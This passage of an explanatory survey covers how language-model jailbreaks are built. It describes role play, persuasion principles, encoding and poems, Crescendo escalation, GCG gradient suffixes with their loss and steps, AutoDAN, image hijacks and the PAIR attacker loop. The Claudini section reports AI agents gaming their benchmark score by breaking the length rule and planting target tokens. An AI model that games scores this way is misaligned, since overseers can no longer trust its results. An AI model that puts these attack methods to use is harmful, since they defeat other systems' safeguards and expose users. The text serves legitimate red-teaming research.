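If mismatched generalisation is a large part of the problem, a model should resist some kinds of attack completely and fail badly on others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found this pattern when it ran 30 published attacks on a standard set of harmful requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, six attacks never worked and one succeeded 94% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fully resisted half of the attacks, but one succeeded 82% of the time. Training on a particular kind of attack should also protect a model against that kind but not against others. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained this way for role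 play, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but other methods still worked on it.

Competing objectives should cause failures even on inputs that safety training covers well, because adding more training examples doesn't remove the conflict. Role play is a familiar attack by now, but it was still among the most effective kinds of attack on eight open models in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. This is consistent with a lasting conflict between objectives, although a new role-play prompt might also succeed because it differs too much from the training examples.

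Of these explanations, only the theorem predicts how prompt length should matter. It predicts that a much rarer behaviour needs only a slightly longer prompt. Short jailbreaks don't contradict it, because its formula gives a sufficient length and shorter prompts may also work. If a model resisted however long the prompt became, that would suggest the model doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

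If jailbreaks work by weakening an internal refusal feature, successful attacks should weaken it most. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found almost no relationship between success and the suppression of safety features (a correlation of −0.13). Success correlated more strongly with changes in the paths by which the input influenced the output (0.46), as though the computation had bypassed the safety features. The reported significance levels imply only about 30 cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of suppression.

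If refusal is shallow, deeper training should help most against attacks that depend on getting past the opening. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, deeper training nearly eliminated harmful responses when the attacker supplied the opening, but only halved the success of machine-found strings on the same instructions. The purple experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because the strings made the model start its reply with the forbidden word, defeating the training at the tokens where it should have been strongest.

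## How do people write such inputs by hand?

Many of the best-known jailbreaks came from hobbyists, who wrote them in plain language and shared them on internet forums. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods from the literature and the team's own tests into 50 strategies. Many of these put the request inside a story, argue with the model, disguise the words, or approach the subject gradually over several messages.

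### Role play and fiction

A customer of the paint shop could ask its assistant for a short scene in which an art teacher explains what red and blue make. In most stories the teacher would explain it, and refusing would spoil the scene, so the model faces the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues described. In a popular variant, the user asks the model to imitate another AI system that has no rules.

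For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and other websites. Of these, 141 used role play and 218 asked the model to simulate an imaginary AI. The prompts averaged almost 300 words, and longer ones tended to work slightly better. The researchers combined them with harmful questions, sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and employed six people to label the replies. Role-play prompts avoided a refusal 24% of the time, imaginary-AI prompts 27%, and prompts that mixed several methods 29%. These percentages include vague replies that would not have helped an attacker.

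Four of the prompts had an average success rate above 50% across the three models. The researchers altered the most effective one to find out why it worked. Changing the characters' names made little difference, but removing either the description of an unscrupulous character or the instruction never to refuse cut its success rate almost in half.

### Persuasion

The customer might instead tell the assistant that the shop's owner has approved the question, or that other customers got an answer. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, suggest that models learn to respond to such appeals from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours. Later training, which rewards polite and cooperative replies, may strengthen this tendency.

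The researchers, who included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested his seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before they reply. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type. Across all 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

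Commitment, which means getting the model to agree to an easier, related request first, raised compliance the most, from 47% to 83%. Appeals to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%, and claims about what other people do raised it from 57% to 76%. Authority, scarcity, flattery and returning a favour each added between seven and ten percentage points. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because a principle's effect depended heavily on its wording.

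The control rates look high for requests of this kind, but the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss. The experiment therefore shows that persuasion can change a model's decision in borderline cases. It is much weaker evidence about requests that a model almost always refuses.

*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study by the same group, found a larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini, where persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models' reasoning may explain part of the difference, since it sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter the model. But the earlier study also used a milder request, for the model to insult the user, so the results aren't directly comparable.

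### Translation and encoding

The earlier question about the German word *lila* is an attack that changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. People also do this with misspellings, lookalike letters from other alphabets, codes such as Base64, and languages with little text online. These attacks rely on mismatched generalisation.

People can disguise a harmful request by changing only its style. 虎嗅网's *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), a Chinese article on manipulating chatbots, describes an experiment in which researchers in Rome rewrote 1,200 dangerous requests as poems. The change made AI models much more likely to comply. One explanation is that safety training concentrates on plainly worded requests, and the models treated the poems as a literary exercise.

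### Gradual escalation

A patient customer might ask first about the robes of Roman emperors, then how dyers coloured them, and eventually what people call that shade today. None of these messages looks much like an attempt to get the forbidden word. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named this approach Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker keeps referring back to what the model just wrote, so most of the sensitive wording comes from the model. The researchers attribute its success to language models' tendency to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially their own.

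Researchers tried Crescendo by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, with ten tasks that ranged from a profane rant to weapon instructions. It worked on 69 of the 70 model-task combinations. In two of those cases, a filter in Google's chat service caught the output, and the researchers confirmed the success by using the model without the filter. They allowed themselves up to four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the rejected message and sent it again, which also removed the refusal from the conversation.

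Llama 2 70B is an open model, so the researchers could read its token probabilities and measure how much each step contributed. They used a harmless sequence of three messages that went from the history of swearing to one particular swear word, and then to a request for a paragraph using it. After both earlier messages, the model had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to the final request. If the researchers left out the first message, the chance fell to 17.3%. If the last message named the word instead of referring back to it, the chance was below 1%. They judged agreement by the first word of the reply. This is a crude measure, but experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that the opening often determines the rest of the reply.

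One participant in the study by Yu and colleagues had proposed the same idea of moving step by step from a harmless question to the real one. The researchers tested it briefly, and it failed halfway, when the questions became more obviously malicious. Russinovich and colleagues could continue from that point by taking back a refused message and rewording it.

### A comparison in a classroom

These studies used different models and requests, so they can't show which family works best. Giarrusso and colleagues compared the families in one setting. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks between them, such as drawing out biased statements, getting harmful information or making the model reveal a secret word. Of their 1,364 conversations, which had about three adversarial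 messages each, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

| Method | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False premises, planted examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Role play and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 289 | 13.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claiming special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 9.4% |
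| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Every family did better than a plain request, but the differences between families are small and hard to interpret. Most conversations combined several methods, so successes counted under role play may have depended on another method. Encoding may have done badly because a model of this size can't read codes well, a weakness that also protected GPT-3.5 Turbo from Base64. Some narrower techniques stood out more. Prefix injection, which often means telling the model how to begin its reply, worked 31.1% of the time.

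The list of techniques also helped GPT-5 detect jailbreak attempts. When the researchers showed it only the attacker's side of 91 successful conversations, it classified 66% as attempted jailbreaks, and 78% when its instructions included the list.

### Beginners and experts

Yu and colleagues also watched people write jailbreaks from scratch. They recruited 92 participants, half of whom rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below on a ten-point scale. Each participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Half of the lower-rated group and half of the others could use ChatGPT for help.

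The self-described experts got detailed answers more often, but many beginners succeeded too. Most beginners (39 of 46) started by asking for the story, and the model refused every time. Then 21 of them made small changes to the same request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. The beginners who succeeded had changed their approach. Some invented a protective purpose for the story, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

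Experts mostly imitated prompts they already knew, while beginners' ideas were more varied. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. The study is good evidence that jailbreaking GPT-3.5 didn't require special training. But a fake news story is a fairly mild request, and GPT-3.5 was already less advanced than GPT-4, which had resisted the collected prompts much better.

### Skilled people against stronger defences

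*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences against jailbreaks, each a modified version of Llama 3 8B. The researchers worked mainly at Scale AI, a company that does commercial red teaming, and most of their testers had attacked several leading models before their release. The testers used an ordinary chat window and had no access to the model's internals. Up to three testers could try each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes per tester, and an attempt counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o classed it as one.

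For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks against three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The automated attacks broke 8.3% of the requests against one defence and 10.0% against another, while people broke 51.7% and 75.4%. The third defence was weak against both, at 68.3% for the automated attacks and 87.9% for people. People also broke 70.4% of requests against the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet that had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests. People's successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

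The human testers could hold a conversation, whereas each automated attack had to succeed in a single message. This gave the humans an important advantage, since more than 90% of their successes took more than one message. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks, which also use several messages, got past circuit breakers, a defence that had cut the success of single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. People had a 51.7% success rate against the same type of defence in the Scale study. The requests were different and the automated scoring was sometimes wrong, but the similar rates suggest that much of the human advantage came from the conversation.

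Skill at conversation also has limits. Li and colleagues asked their testers to recover biological knowledge that a technique was supposed to have removed from a model. After 240 hours, they had recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the share that the automated attacks recovered combined. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, and the researchers suspected that experts would have done better.

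### Learning from a refusal

People can also use the information in a refusal. Suppose the paint shop's assistant replies, "I'm not allowed to name that colour." The customer now knows that the rule is about a word and can look for a question that seems unrelated to it. If the assistant had said that it only discusses orders, the customer could have asked the same thing while pretending to place one. A tool that runs through a list of templates, or searches for a string of tokens, would record both replies as failures without using the difference between them. Some early tools did rewrite their prompts after a refusal, but all six in the Scale study had to fit the whole attack into one message.

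Attackers can target the reasons a model gives for refusing. Antipov (2026), in *Сыграли на чувстве справедливости*, reported on a researcher who convinced a model that its refusal looked sexist and then gradually got the forbidden answers. Skilled attackers also know when to abandon a conversation. In the Scale study, if the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started over without seeing the first tester's attempts, which kept the second from repeating the same approach. None of these studies measured how much each habit contributes, so the case for reading refusals carefully rests mostly on examples.

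### Contests

Human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, according to Li and colleagues. Public contests are a cheaper way to find skilled people and collect their work, because most entrants don't win a prize. Giarrusso and colleagues report that one early contest, HackAPrompt, collected about 600,000 adversarial prompts.

Gray Swan, the security company behind Cygnet, has run a contest platform called the Arena since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described the first competition to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. He said that open models from Chinese companies often failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to jailbreak, but clever contestants could usually do it within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

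Gray Swan relaunched the platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The new competition is about indirect prompt injection, which takes a somewhat different skill from persuading a chatbot. Contestants have to set up more complicated attacks, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but he says keeping them engaged takes a lot of work.

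Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it can invite the best contestants to work on real tests for clients. Some of that work happens in private arenas, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and may attack models without their usual safeguards. Gray Swan benefits commercially if people think good testers are scarce, but Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

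### Which methods still work?

Prompts that people copy from the internet have probably lost the most effectiveness. According to 虎嗅网, developers soon blocked the early role-play tricks because they were easy to recognise. Role play in general has kept working for longer, at least on the open models in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Disguises seem to follow a similar pattern, since developers can easily add a familiar code to the training data, but the experiment with poems shows that a new disguise can still work.

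Persuasion had a smaller effect on the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested than on GPT-4o mini, though it still raised compliance on all three.

Long conversations that adapt to the model's replies have the best evidence of continuing to work. 虎嗅网 describes how testers at Mindgard, a security company, spent 25 turns undermining and flattering Claude Sonnet 4.5 until it gave instructions for an explosive. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports an automated multi-turn attack that succeeded 71% of the time against the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4, with one attempt per request. Both models date from 2025, and Fredrikson says developers have made their models substantially more robust since the first Arena. Mindgard's result is also a single success, so it doesn't show how often the approach fails.

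## How does an algorithm search for them using the model's own gradients?

An attacker who has a model's weights can use a program to search for adversarial inputs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a short string of tokens, called the suffix, to the end of a request, then changes the suffix one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply in a chosen way. The purple experiment used a search of this kind.

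### A target the program can measure

In principle, the program could generate a full reply to every trial suffix and ask a judge whether it was harmful. That would be slow, and a verdict of "no" wouldn't show whether the suffix had come close. GCG instead fixes an opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is the name of that colour", and measures how likely the model is to produce it. For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and an opening made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the loss is

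$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid q\oplus s,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. This is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability. It is about 4.6 if the opening has a 1% chance, 0.7 if it has a 50% chance, and zero if it is certain.

Targeting only the opening of a reply is often enough because refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found. Zou and colleagues make the opening repeat the request. If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that replaces the request with a harmless one, such as "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would agree to that instead. They also avoid using a complete harmful answer as the target, since a request has many possible answers and the model may be unlikely to give that particular one.

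### Why text is harder than pictures

A program can change a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient predicts the effect of such a small change quite accurately, so the program can improve a picture through many small steps. It can't do this with text, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "tin" to "jam". Every change replaces a whole token, and the gradient may predict the effect of such a large change poorly.

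Trying every possible string is also impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are $100{,}000^{25}=10^{125}$ different 25-token strings (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025, *May I have your Attention?*). Some earlier methods treated tokens as if they could be blended, then converted the result back into real tokens. Zou and colleagues tested whether two of these methods could make Vicuna 7B, a small open chatbot, produce exact harmful sentences. Neither ever succeeded, while GCG succeeded 88% of the time.

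### One step of the search

GCG uses the gradient to suggest replacements, then tests some of them by computing the actual loss. The software represents each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the current token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The loss is also defined for fractional entries, although they correspond to no real text, so the software can compute a gradient for each entry. If $g_{i,v}$ is the gradient for token $v$ at position $i$, replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,v}-g_{i,x_i}$.

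Each step of GCG then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, make a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Create a batch of $B$ trial suffixes. Each copies the current suffix but replaces one token, at a random position, with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every trial suffix to find its true loss, and continue from the one with the lowest.

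Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes with $k=256$, $B=512$ and 500 steps. At each step, the program tested about a tenth of the 5,120 possible swaps on the shortlists. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical to GCG but chooses one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. With the same number of trials, AutoPrompt produced the exact harmful sentences 25% of the time, and GCG did so 88% of the time.

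For a small example with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary contains only "tin", "jam" and "sky". The suffix has two words and the target opening is "Purple". The current suffix is "tin tin", which gives "Purple" a 1% chance and therefore a loss of 4.61. Four single swaps are possible:

| New suffix | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss | Chance of "Purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky tin | 2.3 | 5.30 | 0.5% |
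| jam tin | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| tin jam | 3.0 | 3.22 | 4% |
| tin sky | 4.9 | not tested | not tested |

With $k=1$, the shortlist for the first position is "sky" and the shortlist for the second is "jam", so the program tests "sky tin" and "tin jam". The gradient made "sky tin" look better, but it halves the chance of "Purple", while "tin jam" quadruples that chance. The program therefore continues from "tin jam" and must compute new gradients, because the old ones described the effect of changing "tin tin".

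The search chooses tokens, but a chat window accepts text, and the software may split the pasted text into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any swap whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

### Do the gradients help?

Pandya and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlists with random tokens and changed nothing else. They tested this on models trained to ignore instructions planted in data, trying to make them output the word "Hacked" on 50 examples. The random version reached about the same loss as the original when averaged over several runs, and a lucky starting string made more difference than the gradients did.

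Hofer and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Random proposals succeeded in about 33% of attempts to hijack an agent, and gradient-based ones in about 25%. Both studies concern prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction isn't necessarily harmful in itself, so gradients might be more useful for overcoming refusals. An attacker who uses random proposals still needs the model's probabilities, because the program has to calculate the loss of every trial.

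Against a hardened version of Llama 3 8B, Pandya and colleagues raised GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 45% on 40 examples by lengthening the adversarial string from 20 tokens to 35. The rate rose to 72.5% when they started with a loss that favored strings that concentrated the model's attention on the attacker's instruction, and later switched to the usual loss.

### One suffix for many requests

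A suffix that works on one request may fail on the next. To find one that works more widely, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for many requests $q_j$, each with its own opening $t^{(j)}$, and for several models $m$:

$$\min_s\ \sum_m\sum_j -\log p_m\big(t^{(j)}\mid q_j\oplus s\big).$$

The program starts with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than starting with every request at once. The search takes much longer when one string must work on many requests. Hofer and colleagues needed about an hour and a half per run to attack a single task with GCG, but about 22 hours to find one string for 18 tasks.

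Adding gradients from several models usually requires them to divide text into the same tokens, which restricts the choice of models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids this restriction with a random search that needs only the models' output scores. The search can therefore combine models with different vocabularies, and the paper credits this variety with improving transfer to closed models.

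### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues first made a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. With these, GCG got Vicuna 7B to comply with 99% of the requests and the 7B chat version of Llama 2 to comply with 56%. They then optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. Surprisingly, the shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than the individual ones, perhaps because summing over many requests gave the search a steadier signal. A reply counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, so these figures may include answers of little practical use.

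The most striking result was that suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chatbots, also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They tested them on 388 requests:

| Model | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
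| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column uses a looser standard, counting a request as broken if any of the suffixes works. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to fail on each request, because its replies varied. For GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had resisted the suffixes, and got nearly all of them to work.

### Why does transfer sometimes work?

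Zou and colleagues suggested that suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that a longer search could make transfer worse. In one run, success on closed models rose for the first half and then declined, although the loss on the open models kept falling slightly. The suffix had apparently begun to depend on peculiarities of the open models.

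In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for why some suffixes also work on requests they weren't made for. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models, and then tried the suffixes on other requests. On all four models, suffixes that moved the model's internal activity further from the refusal direction succeeded more often. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one was a weak predictor of success.

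This evidence is much broader than the single string Arditi and colleagues examined. It also conflicts with the near-zero correlation that *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* reported from far fewer cases.

Suffixes made on a 1B version of Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on a 3B version of Qwen 2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, but suffixes made on Qwen rarely worked on Llama. This may be because a suffix that can overcome a firm refusal can also overcome a weaker one. If so, attackers may have trouble using suffixes made on small open models against better-defended closed ones.

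Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward suffixes for moving the model away from refusal. On Llama 3.2, the share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. This supports the explanation, but even the improved suffixes nearly always failed.

### AutoDAN's genetic search

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps GCG's target but searches for readable prose. It starts with a handwritten jailbreak and has a language model reword it many times to produce a population of prompts. It scores each prompt by how likely it makes the chosen opening. It then keeps the best prompts unchanged and replaces the rest with "offspring" of prompts picked at random, with a preference for high scores.

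The program produces offspring by swapping sentences between two prompts. For example, if one message to the paint shop sets its question in an art class and another says that the manager has approved it, an offspring might do both. A language model then rewords some of the offspring to add variety. The program also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. It stops when it runs out of attempts or the target model's reply contains no stock refusal phrase. The program needs the model's probabilities for scoring but doesn't need gradients.

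Liu and colleagues used a language model to check whether replies actually answered the requests. By this measure, AutoDAN succeeded on 66% of 520 requests with Llama 2 7B, compared with 43% for GCG. AutoDAN prompts made on Llama 2 worked on 73% of requests with GPT-3.5, compared with 15% for GCG prompts. But AutoDAN prompts made on Vicuna worked on only 6.5% of requests with Llama 2, so readable text didn't guarantee transfer to a more resistant model. They ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, and acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when the model has a strong one.

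GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter can easily detect them. A common measure is *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less accurately. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. On Llama 2, GCG's prompts had an average perplexity of 1,028, compared with 54 for AutoDAN's and 23 for the handwritten original. When Liu and colleagues added a filter that rejected text with a higher perplexity than ordinary requests, the share of GCG prompts that avoided a refusal fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama 2. The filter didn't reduce AutoDAN's success.

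### Optimised images

Some language models also accept pictures, so an attacker can again make small, continuous changes. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that combines an image encoder with Llama 2 13B. They used gradients to adjust a picture's pixels until the model tended to give a chosen response, whatever text accompanied the picture.

LLaVA complied with 4% of 100 harmful requests when shown an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower. It complied with 92% after each pixel was changed by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, which is barely visible. With a text suffix from GCG instead, it complied with 82%. The gap was much wider when the goal was to make the model output one exact sentence, with images succeeding 99% of the time and text suffixes 13.5%.

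With no limit on the changes, the picture worked on only 64% of the harmful requests. The researchers think the model was producing the target opening without going on to answer. Since the model's weights stayed fixed, this would mean that the search had fitted the picture too closely to the opening.

The images didn't transfer to other models. An image optimised on two models to produce the exact sentence worked 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third. This kind of image attack was therefore a much greater threat to people who deployed open models than to closed services.

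### AI agents that improve the search

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could produce better ones. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of more than 30 existing methods. It then repeatedly read the results so far, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it to find adversarial strings and decided what to try next.

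In the main experiment, each algorithm had to find a 15-token string that made a model output ten random tokens. Because the targets were random, the agent couldn't exploit their meaning. Each attack could use $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, enough to run a model with seven billion weights over 25 tokens nearly 300,000 times. The agent ran 100 experiments, moving between three small open models when progress slowed.

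For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to find better settings for 25 of the existing methods, with 100 trials each. The agent had beaten the best of these by its sixth experiment, and eventually reached a loss ten times lower on the model used for tuning. On new targets across five models, its best algorithms had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method and 4.43 for the original GCG. On Llama 2 7B, however, a tuned version of GCG did better, with a loss of 3.05, while the agent's two best algorithms had losses above 4.

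Gradients seemed to help more here than in the prompt-injection studies. The random search from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* had an average loss of 13.01, far worse than GCG's. This difference between the studies may be because forcing a model to output ten unrelated tokens is much harder than getting it to say "Hacked".

The agent's algorithms also worked on a task it hadn't practised. The researchers tried them on Meta-SecAlign 70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm made the model output "Hacked" on 100% of the 50 test examples, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. Each attack still used the 70B model's own weights, so the strings didn't have to transfer from another model. The agent's algorithms also outperformed existing ones against an open safeguard model from OpenAI.

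Most of the progress came from combining old ideas and adjusting settings. The agent's more original contributions were ways to escape dead ends, such as changing a few tokens at random when the loss stopped falling. To test how much the agent depended on earlier work, the researchers gave it only GCG and internet access. Its best loss on one model was then 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. The result is good evidence that agents can improve a well-studied attack, but weaker evidence that they can invent a new kind.

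Agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the attack. In one run, Claude made the string longer than the rules allowed and started new searches from earlier winning strings. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the target tokens into the starting string, a shortcut the researchers excluded from the main comparison.

*Claudini* recommends that any proposed defence be required to survive this kind of automated search. That seems a sensible minimum for a model whose weights will be public, but for a closed model it means testing the defence against a stronger attacker than most users could be.

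### What remains difficult in 2026

Gradient-based attacks still work on some open models. Najmuldeen and Mousavi attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in October 2026 using only 150 steps of GCG. The suffixes it produced didn't generally make the models much less capable. When the researchers attached the strongest suffix to every question in a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.1% to 60.5%.

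But an attacker who has the weights can usually train the refusals away, so the strongest closed models are a more attractive target for a search. To attack those models, the attacker has to rely on transfer.

Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them on other models. The injections succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on Qwen3 32B, a larger model from the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, those optimised on many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. These models date from 2025, and hijacking an agent isn't the same as overcoming a refusal, so the figures are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks of the newest models.

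Studies of jailbreaks often use even older targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a suffix on Vicuna 7B that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it reports low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SALSA* (November 2026) uses suffixes from several open models to train a generator of new ones, but the only closed models it tests are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. High success on GPT-3.5 is therefore poor evidence that a suffix would work on a leading model today. Attackers without the weights may do better with plain-language attacks written by another language model. In tests on Qwen3 4B by Hofer and colleagues, these attacks succeeded about twice as often as GCG.

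## How does one language model attack another?

An *attacker model* is a language model that writes adversarial inputs for another model, the *target model*. It writes in ordinary language, usually needs only black-box access, and can read the target's refusal before trying again. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, an attacker model wrote the plain-language attacks that did better than GCG.

### Model-written test questions

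In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, given a written prompt to make it polite. Gopher also wrote the test questions. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on labelled conversations, estimated the probability $r$ that each reply was offensive.

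In the simplest method, the researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Of the half a million questions it generated, 3.7% drew a reply that the judge classed as offensive, so the method found 18,444 such replies without anyone writing a question by hand.

The researchers then tried to raise the rate. They put five of the earlier questions into the prompt as examples, drawing each with a weight of $e^{10r}$, where $r$ was the score of the reply it had drawn. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 0.1. They also trained Gopher directly on the questions that had worked. They used reinforcement learning as well, in which the model tries out questions and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

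Adding examples raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. Training on successful questions worked about as often but produced less varied questions. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. A developer who wants to know all the ways a chatbot can fail learns little from many versions of the same question.

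A milder form of reinforcement learning produced questions about as successful and varied as those of paid human testers. More of the testers' questions were themselves offensive (36%, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning), so people and models probably find different failures.

### The PAIR loop

Perez and colleagues' simplest method generates all its questions without looking at the replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, added feedback after every attempt. They called the method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. Each round works as follows:

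1. The attacker model reads the goal and the record of earlier attempts, writes down what to improve, and writes a new prompt.
2. The target model replies to that prompt.
3. A judge decides whether the reply fulfils the goal.
4. If it doesn't, the software adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker model's record, and the next round begins.

The target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so only the attacker model has a record of what has failed.

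Suppose the goal is to make the paint shop's assistant say "purple", and the judge is a program that looks for the word. The attacker model first asks what red and blue make. The assistant replies that the result is somewhere between the two, and the judge returns 0. The attacker model notes that the assistant will discuss the mixture but not name it, and that a story might require the name. In the second round, it requests a scene in which an art teacher labels a colour wheel. The assistant writes the scene but leaves one label blank, and the judge returns 0 again. The attacker model notes that any mention of colours seems to trigger the rule, so it asks which album Prince released in 1984. The assistant answers "Purple Rain", which contains the word, and the loop stops.

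Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops for each request and stopped each after three rounds. This gave the attacker a query budget of at most 90 replies from the target per request. They chose many short loops because most successes came in the first or second round, and in loops of more than 50 rounds the attacker model tended to repeat itself. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from trying many different openings, and somewhat less from refining them.

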